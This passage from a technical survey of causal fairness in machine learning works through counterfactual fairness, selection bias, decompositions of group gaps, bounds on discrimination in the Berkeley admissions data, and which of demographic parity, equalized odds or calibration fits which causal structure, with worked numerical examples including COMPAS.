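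Both models also need further assumptions to learn anything about the hidden variable. The Level 2 equations make GPA, LSAT and first-year grades independent of one another given K, race and sex, much like naive Bayes. In a linear version, write w_G, w_L and w_F for the effects of K on the three scores. Among students of the same race and sex, the covariance of GPA and LSAT is w_G w_L, and the other two pairs work the same way. Therefore

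w_G² = Cov(GPA, LSAT) × Cov(GPA, grade) / Cov(LSAT, grade),

and the data determine how strongly each score reflects K, except for its sign.

The data don't determine the average of K in each group. If one group scores 8 points lower on the entrance exam, race may have lowered its scores by 8 points, or the group may have less K on average, perhaps because of worse schools. Both explanations fit the data equally well once the other coefficients are adjusted. The model assumes that K is independent of race, which rules out the second explanation, so it treats the whole gap as a distortion of the scores.

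### Law students are a selected group

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, argue that this independence will usually fail even if it holds in the general population. A person's sex at birth is close to random, so it may well be independent of hidden traits among everyone born in a country. But people in the law-school data had to finish college, take the entrance exam and apply. Both sex and grades affect whether someone does all this, so inclusion in the data is a collider. Looking only at law students therefore creates a correlation between sex and the hidden trait.

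The clearest example is a disability that halves the time a person can study. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all graduates are exceptionally able, whether or not they have the disability. Among graduates without it, 40% of the exceptionally able and 20% of the rest apply to law school. Among those with it, the figures are 20% and 2%. Then two-thirds of the applicants without the disability are exceptionally able, compared with 91% of those with it. A model that assumes the same distribution of ability in both groups of applicants will underrate those with the disability. Correcting for such disadvantages was the main attraction of counterfactual fairness.

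Selection does no harm if the data cover the whole population or a random sample of it. Otherwise, it does no harm only if changing a person's sex would multiply the chance of being in the data by the same factor for everyone. In the example, the disability multiplies this chance by 1/2 for the able and by 1/10 for the rest.

This condition can sometimes be disproved. The Adult census data contain about half as many women as men, partly because they include only people who worked and earned above a minimum. If the condition held, a woman with any given features would have at most about a 48% chance of being included. But the dataset includes every woman in the census who met the inclusion rules, so her chance was 100%. Fawkes and colleagues conclude that no model with independent background variables gives the right counterfactuals for sex on Adult, which also undermines the path-specific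 results of Nabi and Shpitser and of Chiappa and Gillam on these data. Such a model still ensures demographic parity among the people in the dataset, but that guarantee is statistical, not causal.

### Later work on the same students

In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) used the law-school data to train a model that predicts from GPA and LSAT whether a student's first-year grades will be above the median. Given one student above the median and one below, the model ranked them correctly 63% of the time. Given one white and one non-white student, it ranked the white student higher 89% of the time. For gender the figure was 50%, no better than chance. Race was not an input, but the model separated students by race better than by the grades it was trained to predict. The exact figure for race may not be reliable, because 93% of the students in this version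 of the data are white and some non-white students were removed when the data was prepared.

In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) try to recover some of the accuracy that Level 2 loses. Two students with the same ability may have different scores for reasons unrelated to race, such as a distracting neighbour. When the researchers change S in their version of the three steps, they also redraw these chance factors. A model is then counterfactually fair if, among people with the same hidden trait, its predictions have the same distribution in every group. The model may therefore still use scores that partly reflect luck.

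Their method adjusts the output of an already trained model. It finds where a student's prediction ranks among those for students of the same race with roughly the same level of the trait, then averages the predictions at that rank across the races, weighted by group size. Suppose that at one level of ability the median prediction is 0.3 for white students and −0.2 for Black students, and 90% of students are white. Both median students get an adjusted prediction of 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × (−0.2) = 0.25.

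They compared this with Kusner's Level 2 model and with a method that enforces demographic parity and ignores the trait. They also inferred the trait in two ways, with Kusner's equations and with a neural network. All figures are relative to the unadjusted model, which scores 1:

| Trait inferred with | Method | Prediction error | Racial gap at the same trait level | Overall racial gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
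| Kusner's equations | Level 2 | 1.086 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| Kusner's equations | Demographic parity | 1.052 | 0.088 | 0.0046 |
| Kusner's equations | Generali Lince and colleagues | 1.054 | 0.0091 | 0.0015 |
| Neural network | Level 2 | 1.003 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Neural network | Demographic parity | 1.024 | 16.6 | 0.0068 |
| Neural network | Generali Lince and colleagues | 1.002 | 0.20 | 0.77 |

With Kusner's equations, the new method is almost as accurate as the one that enforces demographic parity and leaves a much smaller gap between students with the same trait. Both counterfactually fair methods remove nearly all of the overall gap between Black and white students (last column) when they use the equations, but leave 69% and 77% of it, measured as a squared distance, when they use the neural network.

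The Level 2 model uses only the trait, so its predictions can differ by race only if the inferred trait does. Part of the racial gap evidently ended up in the network's estimate of ability. Whether that part is unfair therefore depends on how the trait is inferred, and can't be determined from the definition of counterfactual fairness. Generali Lince and colleagues acknowledge that bias may persist if the trait remains entangled with the sensitive attribute.

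In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) use a different test that leaves everyone's race unchanged. They ask what else about a student would have to be different for the model to give another prediction, and whether the answer is similar for everyone. When they counted the LSAT score among the things that could differ, Kusner's Level 3 model failed. So did a model that made random predictions, because LSAT scores differ between groups whatever the model does. Passing would require changing whatever produces the gap in scores.

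### A hidden qualification that can differ between groups

Sometimes we have good reason to think that the hidden variable does depend on S. American healthcare systems often use a patient's past spending to predict who needs extra help. Black patients spend less than equally sick white patients, partly because they have less money and less trust in the medical system, so spending understates their needs. But they are also sicker on average, and a model that corrected for the spending gap by assuming equal health would ignore this difference.

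*BaBE* (Bayesian Bias Elimination) is a method for such cases. Q is the hidden qualification, here the patient's real health. The graph is S → X ← Q, and S may also be connected to Q. If S influences Q, a decision based on Q is not counterfactually fair, since changing S would change Q. The method instead treats Q as a resolving variable, and is designed to give people with the same Q the same chance of a favourable decision regardless of group.

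Instead of assuming independence, the method requires outside knowledge of how S distorts the feature, expressed as P(X | Q, S). A hospital could get this from a smaller study that measured patients' health directly. This is similar to supplying the error rates of a biased label, except that the errors are in a feature.

For a simple example, suppose a careful study finds that 90% of skilled men and 20% of unskilled men pass a certain test, compared with 70% and 10% of women. In a firm's file, 62% of the men and 40% of the women passed. If q is the share of men who are skilled, then

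0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.62,

so q = 60%. The same calculation for women gives 50%. Bayes' theorem then gives the chance that each applicant is skilled:

| | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.54 / 0.62 = 87% | 0.06 / 0.38 = 16% |
| Women | 0.35 / 0.40 = 88% | 0.15 / 0.60 = 25% |

A fail is weaker evidence of low skill for a woman than for a man, because skilled women fail more often than skilled men. The method accounts for this without assuming that equal shares of men and women are skilled.

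When Q and X have many values, *BaBE* finds the shares by expectation maximisation, starting from equal shares. Unlike the procedure for D_f, it re-estimates only the shares, because the outside study supplies the other probabilities. For the men above, the estimate goes from 50% to 55%, then 57%, and eventually reaches 60%. The method then assigns each person the most likely value of Q. If no value is likely enough, it decides whether Q is more likely to be above or below the required threshold.

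The outside study doesn't have to come from the same population. A cough is more likely to mean lung cancer in a polluted town than in a clean one, so P(Q | X, S) differs between the towns. But lung cancer may cause coughing equally often in both, in which case P(X | Q, S) is the same. In a test on synthetic data, a decision tree trained on people whose Q was known was about as accurate as *BaBE* when the new population resembled the old one. When one group's average Q changed, the tree became less accurate and *BaBE* did better. However, the test kept P(X | Q, S) exactly the same in both populations, and a real user would have to establish that this holds.

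A second test used American health-survey data on 8,243 people. The hidden variable was biological age, estimated from blood and other markers, and the biased feature was age in years. Black people in the survey were biologically older on average than white people of the same age. *BaBE* identified people with a biological age of at least 75 about equally well in both groups and was more accurate overall than two methods that aim for demographic parity.

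The outside knowledge can be too weak to determine the shares. If skilled and unskilled women passed the test equally often, any share of skilled women would fit the data. In general, the shares are unique only if the matrix of probabilities P(X | Q, S) is invertible for each group. The method still gave good estimates in the synthetic tests, where the matrices were not invertible, but it is not guaranteed to do so on other data.

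## Hidden common causes

Most measurements of direct and indirect effects so far assume no hidden common causes. If a hidden cause influences both race and birthplace, part of the gap between racial groups may not be an effect of race. If one influences both a mediator and the decision, comparing people with the same value of the mediator can be misleading.

### Direct, indirect and spurious parts of a gap

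A woman's race and birthplace are correlated because she gets both from her parents, and segregation may have limited where they could live. The double-headed arrow S ↔ Z represents this shared history, where S is her race and Z stands for recorded features, such as birthplace, that correlate with S but are not effects of it. If birthplace influences income (M), and income influences a loan decision (D), the path S ↔ Z → M → D produces a racial gap in loans. *Fair Enough?* (2023) points out that *spurious* effects like this one are causally before the attribute.

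Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, split the gap between two groups into direct, indirect and spurious parts. They use a graph that Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, call the *standard fairness model*. S, Z and M all have arrows to D, S and Z have arrows to M, and S and Z may share hidden common causes (S ↔ Z). Z and M can each contain many features, and the user doesn't need to know how features within a set influence one another. The graph can fit any data on these variables. Its main assumption is that there are no other hidden common causes between the sets.

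The split compares four probabilities:

1. P(D = 1 | S = 0), the recorded rate for group 0
2. P(D(0, M₀) = 1 | S = 1), the rate for group 1 if its members had S = 0
3. P(D(0, M₁) = 1 | S = 1), the same, except that their mediators stay as they are
4. P(D = 1 | S = 1), the recorded rate for group 1

The step from 1 to 2 is the spurious part, since it compares two groups of people under the same value of S. The step from 2 to 3 is the indirect part, and the step from 3 to 4 is the direct part. The three steps always add up to the whole gap. Under the standard fairness model, the recorded data are enough to calculate them:

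Spurious = Σ_{z,m} P(D = 1 | S = 0, m, z) P(m | S = 0, z) [P(z | S = 1) − P(z | S = 0)]

Indirect = Σ_{z,m} P(D = 1 | S = 0, m, z) [P(m | S = 1, z) − P(m | S = 0, z)] P(z | S = 1)

Direct = Σ_{z,m} [P(D = 1 | S = 1, m, z) − P(D = 1 | S = 0, m, z)] P(m | S = 1, z) P(z | S = 1)

In an invented example, 20% of a lender's white applicants and 60% of its Black applicants were born in a poor region, and the rest in a rich one. Among white applicants, 70% of those from the rich region and 40% of those from the poor region have a high income. Among Black applicants, the figures are 60% and 30%. The lender approves 90% of white applicants with a high income and 40% of those without. It approves 80% of Black applicants with a high income and 30% of those without.

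| Birthplaces of | Incomes, given birthplace, of | Treated as | High income | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | White applicants | White | 64% | 72% |
| Black applicants | White applicants | White | 52% | 66% |
| Black applicants | Black applicants | White | 42% | 61% |
| Black applicants | Black applicants | Black | 42% | 51% |

Of the 21-point gap, 6 points are spurious, 5 are indirect and 10 are direct. Income contributes to the spurious part because Black applicants more often come from the poor region, where incomes are lower, and to the indirect part because they earn less than white applicants from the same region.

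Starting the calculation from the other group gives the same three figures here, but it may give different ones in other cases. The natural direct effect for the six Berkeley departments also depended on the starting group, and was zero from one and 7 points from the other.

Splitting a gap into spurious, indirect and direct parts shows how much a reform could reduce it. In a simulated example from Zhang and Bareinboim, the gap is 35.2 points, of which 23.1 are spurious, 4.6 indirect and 7.5 direct. Banning direct discrimination would leave a gap of 27.7 points. In another of their simulations, direct and indirect effects of about 80 points each cancel out and leave a gap of less than one point.

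They also use the split to define when affirmative action is "narrowly tailored", a phrase from American constitutional law. In the loan example, ending direct discrimination would leave an 11-point gap. On their definition, a preference for Black applicants is narrowly tailored if it is worth between 0 and 11 points, because a larger one would create a gap in the other direction. The definition limits only the size of the preference. The lender would still treat people differently by race, which raises the same legal problem as Chiappa and Gillam's correction.

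### Whether the spurious part is unfair

In statistics, "spurious" means only that S did not cause the correlation. When an employer hires educated people and religious applicants have less education, the whole hiring gap between religious and other applicants can be spurious. Many people would accept that gap, but few would accept redlining, which Zhang and Bareinboim also count as spurious discrimination.

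Plečko and Bareinboim give zip code as an example of a feature that belongs in Z. Zhang, Wu and Wu, in their lending example, drew an arrow from race to zip code, which makes zip code a mediator. The same loan refusal is therefore spurious discrimination in the first graph and indirect discrimination in the second. Neither graph is right for every applicant. Some live in an area because landlords elsewhere turned them away, and for them the arrow is right. Others live where their parents did, which S ↔ Z describes better.

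The choice between placing a variable in Z and treating it as a mediator matters most for counterfactual fairness. A lender that bases its decisions on zip code alone satisfies this criterion if zip code belongs in Z, because changing an applicant's race would not change her zip code. The same lender can violate the criterion if zip code is a mediator.

Measures of causal effects also leave out the spurious part. *PopResume* (2026), which tests AI résumé screeners, uses formulas that give both groups the same distribution of Z. These formulas can separate the effects of race or sex along different paths, but a screener could score well on all of them and still select far fewer people from one group.

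### When the common cause is missing from the data

The formulas for the three parts can't be used if nobody recorded Z, or if S has a hidden common cause with M or D. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) describes a way to calculate a range for each part. A program draws thousands of sets of structural equations that fit the data, including equations with hidden causes, and calculates the effect in each. A hidden variable could have infinitely many values, but 17 are enough in a graph with four yes-or-no variables. The program reports the range that contains 95% of the results. This range is narrower than the range of all possible values and depends partly on how the program weights different equations.

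They tried this on COMPAS, the risk-scoring tool, and counted scores above 5 out of 10 as high. Black defendants received a high score 25.4 percentage points more often than others. The program put the spurious part at 23.5 to 27.7 points and the other two parts at zero. However, an algorithm had found the graph, with some help from background knowledge, and no chain of arrows in it leads from race to the score. Changing a defendant's race in that graph can't change the score, so the whole gap must be spurious, whatever its size. Plečko and Bareinboim's graph of COMPAS has arrows from race to juvenile offences, prior offences and the current charge, so all three parts can be nonzero.

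The figure of 23.5 to 27.7 points compares different people, so Rho and colleagues are wrong to describe it as the rise in a person's chance of a high score if that person had been Black. Changing a person's race has no effect along a spurious path. They argue more convincingly that a spurious gap in an algorithm's scores can be unfair, particularly when nobody knows which variables produce it.

For age and sex, the graph had more arrows and the ranges were much wider. The spurious part of the gap between defendants over and under 30 could be anything from −26 to +32 points.

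### Limiting the strength of the hidden cause

A range that allows for every possible hidden cause is often too wide to be useful. *Sensitivity analysis* measures how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion. Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, do this for hidden causes that link S with D, M or Z. The user chooses a number Γ of at least 1. Γ = 1 means there is no hidden cause. With Γ = 2, learning the hidden variable can at most double or halve the odds that a person with a given recorded background belongs to a particular group.

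Suppose half the applicants from a region are Black, and a lender approves 60% of them and 80% of the white applicants. If nothing is hidden, being Black lowers the chance of a loan by 20 percentage points. But perhaps the lender ignores race and approves the 70% of applicants whose parents can guarantee the loan. This would produce the same figures if two-thirds of the applicants without a guarantor are Black. The odds of being Black are then 2 to 1 in that group, compared with 1 to 1 among all the region's applicants, so this explanation requires Γ = 2. If Γ is any smaller, race must have some effect.

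Judging whether Γ = 2 is realistic requires information from outside the lender's file, such as a survey of family wealth in the region.

Schröder and colleagues also train models to keep the worst case within set limits. On synthetic data with a hidden cause linking S and the outcome, an ordinary neural network had a direct effect of 6 to 14 points. A network trained to be fair assuming no hidden causes still had one of 5 to 6 points, while their method reduced it to between 0 and 1.

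They then predicted prison sentences for drug offenders from a survey of American prisoners. The ordinary network predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders, while theirs predicted similar sentences for both groups. The true effects are unknown here, so this doesn't show that the method removed the right amount.

*Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) describes an earlier, similar method for counterfactual fairness. The method calculates how far a hidden common cause could shift the predictions of a model built to be counterfactually fair by someone unaware of that cause. It requires each feature to be a function of its causes plus an error term, as in the Level 3 law-school model.

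### Kruskal's objection

In the Berkeley case, a hidden cause can distort the analysis even if it has nothing to do with sex. Kruskal gave state of residence as an example of a common cause of department and admission. Bhadane and colleagues add technical skills that matter only in certain departments. The graph then contains the path S → M ← U → D, where M is the department and U is the hidden cause.

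Bickel and colleagues compared men and women within departments to block the path S → M → D. Because department is a collider on the path through U, this comparison also opens that path.

Suppose half the men and half the women who apply to a university live in its state. The engineering department admits 80% of residents and 40% of everyone else, regardless of sex. Half the men apply to engineering, wherever they live, but the only women who apply to it are residents. The department then admits 60% of the men and 80% of the women. These rates are close to those of Berkeley's department A, which admitted 62% of men and 82% of women, but in this example sex had no influence on any admission decision.

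A comparison within the department can also miss a real disadvantage. If engineering admitted only 60% of the women, the two rates would be equal, even though every woman who applied had a 20-point lower chance of admission than a man from the same state.

In the Berkeley data, the differences within departments are decent evidence of a direct arrow from sex to admission only if department and admission have no hidden common cause. Such a cause could have produced those differences by itself.

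### Bounds on the controlled direct effect

The controlled direct effect for department A concerns all applicants, but most of them applied to other departments, and nobody knows whether A would have admitted them.

Bickel and colleagues' data for the six largest departments still limit how large the controlled direct effect could be. About 5% of the women applied to A and were admitted, and about 1% applied and were rejected. If all the women had applied to A, between 5% and 99% would have been admitted, depending on how A treated those who in fact applied elsewhere. The corresponding range for men is 19% to 88%. The controlled direct effect, the women's admission rate minus the men's, could therefore be anywhere from about −84 to 80 percentage points, calculated from unrounded rates.

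In general, the lower bound for department m is

P(D = 1, M = m | S = 1) + P(D = 0, M = m | S = 0) − 1,

and the upper bound is

1 − P(D = 0, M = m | S = 1) − P(D = 1, M = m | S = 0).

The distance between the bounds is 2 minus the sum of the share of women and the share of men who applied to the department. The bounds are therefore close together only when almost all women and almost all men apply to the same department. At Berkeley, the narrowest range, for department C, is still 156 percentage points wide.

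These bounds allow for a hidden cause of any strength, even one far stronger than most people would find plausible, so it can be more useful to consider a specific cause. Suppose A admitted 90% of strong applicants and 40% of the others, regardless of sex. To produce the recorded rates, 84% of the women and 44% of the men who applied to A would have to be strong. That difference is large but not absurd, since 31% of the men and only 6% of the women applied to A.

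### Testing for a direct arrow

If there is no direct arrow from sex to admission, the controlled direct effect is zero in every department, so every range must include zero. This gives two conditions for each department m:

P(D = 1, M = m | S = 1) + P(D = 0, M = m | S = 0) ≤ 1

P(D = 0, M = m | S = 1) + P(D = 1, M = m | S = 0) ≤ 1

Without a direct arrow, each person would get the same answer from department m whether they were a man or a woman. The first term in the first condition is a share of people who would get a yes, and the second is a share of people who would get a no. Sex is independent of the hidden causes in this graph, so each kind makes up the same share of men as of women. Nobody can be both kinds, so the two terms can't add up to more than 1.

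These are the *instrumental-variable inequalities*, which Pearl published in 1995. An instrumental variable affects an outcome only through another variable. In a Berkeley graph without the direct arrow, sex is an instrumental variable because it affects admission only through department.

Sometimes the conditions do reveal discrimination. Suppose 90% of men and 90% of women apply to history, which admits 80% of those men and 20% of those women. Then 72% of all men apply to history and are admitted, and 72% of all women apply to history and are rejected. These shares add up to 144%. Without a direct arrow from sex to admission, they could not exceed 100%, even if a hidden cause influenced both department and admission, so there must be a direct arrow. The bounds imply that being a woman rather than a man lowers an applicant's chance of admission to history by 44 to 64 percentage points.

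A violation is evidence of a direct arrow only if sex and admission have no hidden common cause. Bhadane and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable for sex, but it would be harder to defend for race, because a history of segregation can link race with other causes of a decision.

Data that satisfy the conditions could still have come from a graph with a direct arrow. Bhadane and colleagues prove that when S and D each have two values, any such data could also have come from a graph without one, so they call the question undecidable in this case. They also show that no better test is available. The inequalities are the same whether fairness is defined as a missing arrow, as controlled direct effects of zero or as each person's decision staying the same. Testing whether the natural direct effect is zero is weaker, because effects in different departments can cancel out.

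They applied the test to the six Berkeley departments. They started by treating all possible distributions of sex, department and admission as equally likely, updated this with the recorded numbers, and drew a million distributions from the result. All of them satisfied the inequalities, and other starting assumptions made no difference. They concluded that the data cannot settle whether there was discrimination.

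This result is less informative than the million draws make it sound. The data can violate the test only if the share of women who applied to a department and the share of men who applied to it add up to more than 100%. Department C has the highest total, at 44% (32% of women and 12% of men). Even if C had admitted every man and rejected every woman, the data would have passed. Applicants were too spread out across departments for this test to detect discrimination, so the result gives no information about how Berkeley treated men and women.

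The same problem affects the second example, a large Dutch university that awarded a cum laude distinction to 6.57% of male and 3.68% of female PhD students. Unlike the overall gap at Berkeley, this one remained when students were compared within their fields. That would indicate a direct arrow if field and distinction had no hidden common cause, but the question is again undecidable if they have one. Because distinctions are rare, a violation would require more than nine in ten students of one sex to be in a single field.

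Both datasets include only people who applied to graduate school or completed a PhD, so selection may have created further correlations. Bhadane and colleagues note that allowing for selection in the Berkeley data would only add possible explanations, so the question would remain undecidable.

### How many individuals a path harms

Even without hidden common causes, the data can't show exactly how many people a direct or indirect effect harms. In the earlier example of a department where one reader admits only men and the other only women, the average effect of sex is zero, but half the applicants would be admitted as men and rejected as women. The department's admission rates would look the same if sex affected nobody.

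Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, calculate bounds on the share of people harmed along each path. Their main example is a cancer treatment, and they distinguish harm to individuals from disparities between groups, but the definitions also fit an admissions decision. The direct harm of being a woman is

P(D(1, M₀) < D(0, M₀)),

the share of people who would get in as men but not if the university treated them as women and they kept the same department. The indirect harm is P(D(1, M₁) < D(1, M₀)), the share who would lose their place because of the department they would choose as women.

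For a yes-or-no decision, suppose a share p of people would get in if treated as men and a share q if treated as women. The share harmed is at least p − q, or zero if that is negative, and at most the smaller of p and 1 − q. With the two readers, p and q are both one half, so the share harmed is between 0 and 50%.

Recorded features can narrow the range. If half the applicants have excellent grades and a 90% chance of getting in whatever their sex, at most 10% of them can be harmed. If the other half have a 10% chance whatever their sex, at most 10% of them can be harmed. The upper limit across all applicants then falls from 50% to 10%. Yan and colleagues similarly calculate bounds for each group of people with the same features and then average them.

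A benefit along one path can hide harm along another. Suppose half the applicants would be admitted as men. They would be rejected if the university treated them as women in the department they would choose as men, but admitted as women in the department they would choose as women. For the other half, all three outcomes are reversed. Nobody's final result depends on sex, so the total harm is zero, but the direct and indirect harms are each 50%.

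These bounds assume that the recorded features include all the common causes of sex, department and admission. A hidden cause of the kind Kruskal described would widen the bounds.

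## Which statistical criterion fits which structure

Chiappa and Isaac propose using a causal graph of the recorded decision, D, to choose a fairness criterion for a model trained on that decision. If every path from S to D is unfair, demographic parity is appropriate, because a model output R that is independent of S contains none of the unfair influence. If every path is fair, equalized odds or calibration may be appropriate. Both allow R to differ between groups when D does, and only require R and D to disagree in the same way in each group. If any path is unfair, neither equalized odds nor calibration is appropriate, because a model that copies D satisfies both and reproduces the unfair influence.

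The rule does not cover graphs in which some paths from the sensitive attribute to the decision are fair and others unfair. In these graphs, demographic parity removes too much of the attribute's influence, and equalized odds and calibration can remove too little.

### A perfect copy of a biased record

Choi and colleagues generated synthetic data with a known fair decision, D_f, which makes the danger of copying easy to see. Half of each group deserves a yes, but the record has a yes for 45% of women (S = 1) and 65% of men (S = 0). Compare a model that copies the record (R = D) with one that always makes the fair decision (R = D_f):

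| | R = D: women, men | R = D_f: women, men |
|---|---|---|
| Share recommended | 45%, 65% | 50%, 50% |
| Recommended, among those with D = 1 | 100%, 100% | 88.9%, 69.2% |
| Recommended, among those with D = 0 | 0%, 0% | 18.2%, 14.3% |
| D = 1, among those recommended | 100%, 100% | 80%, 90% |
| D = 1, among those not recommended | 0%, 0% | 10%, 40% |

The true positive rates for R = D_f come from Bayes' theorem. The rate is (1/2 × 0.8) / 0.45 = 0.889 for women and (1/2 × 0.9) / 0.65 = 0.692 for men. The rates differ because the recorded decisions applied a stricter standard to women.

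An auditor who required equalized odds or calibration would approve the copy, despite its 20-point gap, and reject the model that is correct about everyone. An auditor who required demographic parity would correctly reject the copy and approve the accurate model, but would also approve decisions made by coin toss.

R = D_f satisfies demographic parity only under the further assumption that equal shares of men and women deserve a yes. If 60% of the men and 40% of the women did, a model that always made the fair decision would fail demographic parity. The right test would then be equalized odds or calibration, with D_f in place of D, which requires outside information about D_f.

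### Choosing between equalized odds and calibration

When every path is fair, Chiappa and Isaac's rule doesn't determine whether to use equalized odds or calibration, which usually conflict. The direction of the arrows in the causal graph can help with this choice.

Suppose the different-experience account, S → M → D, holds for the hypothetical firm, and everyone accepts experience as a reason for a positive decision. Two-thirds of the men and one-third of the women are experienced, and the recruiters marked 80% of experienced applicants and 20% of the others as suitable. A model that recommends exactly the experienced applicants is calibrated, because these percentages are the same for both sexes. But its true positive rate is (2/3 × 0.8) / 0.6 = 89% for men and (1/3 × 0.8) / 0.4 = 67% for women. To equalise the rates using only experience and sex, the firm would have to treat equally experienced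 men and women differently.

A medical test reverses the causal order, because the disease D affects the test result X, and the graph is S → D → X. Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women have the disease, and the test is positive for 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy, whatever their sex. A model that follows the test satisfies equalized odds. But by the same calculation as for the firm's model, a positive result is correct for 86% of the men who receive one and only 73% of the women.

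Both patterns follow from d-separation. In the firm's graph, experience blocks the path between S and D, so D is independent of S given R = M. In the medical graph, the disease blocks the path between S and the test, so R is independent of S given D.

Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, argue that equalized odds is misleading and that the choice of criterion should depend on the information an algorithm uses. They agree with the *infra-marginality* objection to equalized odds. A group's error rates depend on how risk varies within the group, so applying the same threshold to everyone usually produces unequal error rates.

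The firm's model also shows why someone might want equal error rates. A third of the suitable women lack experience, compared with a ninth of the suitable men, so the model misses suitable women more often. Unlike calibration, equalized odds would give the firm a reason to look for other evidence of suitability.

### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS gives defendants a risk score from 1 to 10. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with later records of reoffending. Chiappa and Isaac report the figures in the first four rows below, and the last two rows follow from them by arithmetic.

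| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as reoffending | 52% | 39% |
| Medium or high score (5 to 10) | 58% | 33% |
| Medium or high score, among those with no recorded reoffence | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Low score, among those with a recorded reoffence | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Recorded reoffence, among those with a medium or high score | about 63% | about 59% |
| Recorded reoffence, among those with a low score | about 36% | about 29% |

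ProPublica objected that the false positive rate for Black defendants was almost twice the rate for white defendants. The developer, Equivant (formerly Northpointe), replied that its scores were sufficiently calibrated. Later analyses supported this reply, but because recorded reoffending rates differed between the two groups, the scores could not also have had equal error rates.

The case for calibration is that a judge needs a score of 7 to mean the same risk for every defendant. If it meant a 60% chance of reoffending for one group and 45% for another, the judge would have to consider race to interpret it. Equal error rates could also require a court to set different thresholds by race, and therefore to release some defendants while detaining others with a lower risk.

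The case for equal error rates starts from the people harmed by mistakes. Nearly half of the Black defendants with no recorded reoffence had a medium or high score, and calibration does not limit that share. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) connect this kind of concern with the principle "innocent until proven guilty", which treats convicting an innocent person as an especially serious error.

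Chiappa and Isaac reject both criteria for COMPAS. They cite research showing that police concentrate patrols and stops on a few neighbourhoods, many of them poor and non-white. Race therefore influences recorded reoffending through neighbourhood (the direct arrow in their graph) and through prior arrests. If these paths are unfair, a model can satisfy either criterion and still reproduce the effects of uneven policing, so the conflict between the criteria is irrelevant.

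If equal shares of Black and white defendants really reoffended, and the police never recorded a reoffence that didn't happen, then the gap in recorded reoffending (52% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants) would come entirely from uneven policing. White reoffenders would have been caught three-quarters as often as Black ones (39/52 = 0.75). If the police caught every Black reoffender, a score of 60% calibrated to recorded reoffending would correspond to a true risk of 60% for a Black defendant and 80% for a white one. Equal error rates would also mislead, because a perfect predictor of real reoffending would appear to have a false positive rate of zero for Black defendants and 21% (13/61) for white defendants.

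Defenders of either criterion can reply that nobody has shown that the true rates are equal. If the police caught the same share of reoffenders in both groups, the true rates would differ in the same proportion as the recorded ones. Demographic parity would then rule out even a perfect predictor, which is one of Hardt and colleagues' objections to it. The choice of criterion for COMPAS therefore depends on how much of the 13-point gap comes from policing. If policing accounts for only part of the gap, and courts may consider the rest, none of the three criteria fits.

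### Label errors and selection

Anthis and Veitch match the statistical criteria to counterfactual fairness, which requires that changing a person's S would not change R. They divide the features into those S influences (W) and those it does not (V). A counterfactually fair model can use only V, so they ask which criterion such a model satisfies under different kinds of bias in the data.

Their results need three conditions:

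- S has no common cause with the features or with D.
- The graph is *faithful*, meaning that no effects cancel out exactly.
- The association between S and D is *purely spurious*, a term they define in an unusual way. It means that D is independent of all the features given V and S, so W provides no extra information about D.

This last condition excludes the path S → M → D when M adds information about D. For the Berkeley graph without hidden common causes, Bhadane and colleagues prove that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. The 14-point gap in the six largest departments would therefore violate counterfactual fairness even if choice of department explained the whole gap and everyone considered that path fair.

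**Errors in the label.** The graph is V → D_f → D ← S, with a separate arrow S → W. In Anthis and Veitch's example, D_f is whether someone commits a crime and D is whether the authorities record and prosecute it. Race affects the recording but not the crime. The collider D blocks the path between V and S, so a model that uses only V satisfies demographic parity. Conditioning on D opens the path, which breaks equalized odds. The arrow S → D breaks calibration.

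**Selection on the label.** I = 1 marks people in the dataset. The graph is V → D → I ← S, again with S → W. For example, people with a disease and richer people are both more likely to have laboratory tests. Looking only at people with tests opens the path between V and S at the collider I. Conditioning on D closes it, so the model satisfies equalized odds.

**Selection on the features.** The graph is D ← V → I ← S, with S → W. A bank may have repayment data only for its own customers, who chose the bank partly because of their finances and partly because of S. Restricting the data to customers conditions on I, which opens the path between D and S. Conditioning on V closes it, so calibration holds if R retains the information in V about D.

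Three invented examples show the pattern in numbers. The model in each uses one yes-or-no feature, V, and recommends or flags everyone who has it:

1. In the synthetic data on men and women, 80% of deserving people and 20% of undeserving people have a degree.
2. Half of all rich and poor people have a disease. A symptom occurs in 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. Among the rich, 90% of the ill and 60% of the healthy get tested, compared with 60% and 15% among the poor.
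3. Half of all white and Black people have high savings, and 90% of high savers repay their loans, compared with 50% of low savers. A bank's customers include 60% of white high savers and 40% of white low savers, but 40% and 10% of the corresponding Black groups.

| Example | Groups | Share with R = 1 | R = 1, among those with D = 1 | D = 1, among those with R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the label | Women, men | 50%, 50% | 73%, 62% | 66%, 80% |
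| Selection on the label | Rich, poor | 56%, 68% | 80%, 80% | 86%, 94% |
| Selection on the features | White, Black | 60%, 80% | 73%, 88% | 90%, 90% |

Only one criterion holds in each row, and the figures for people with D = 0 and R = 0 follow the same pattern.

In their proof of the calibration result, Anthis and Veitch treat knowing R as equivalent to knowing V, which is wrong if R discards information. Suppose customers with high, medium and low savings repay 90%, 60% and 20% of the time, and a bank approves those with high or medium savings. If two-thirds of approved white customers and one-third of approved Black customers have high savings, 80% and 70% of them will repay. The decision uses only savings (V), but it isn't calibrated. A score equal to each customer's chance of repayment would be calibrated.

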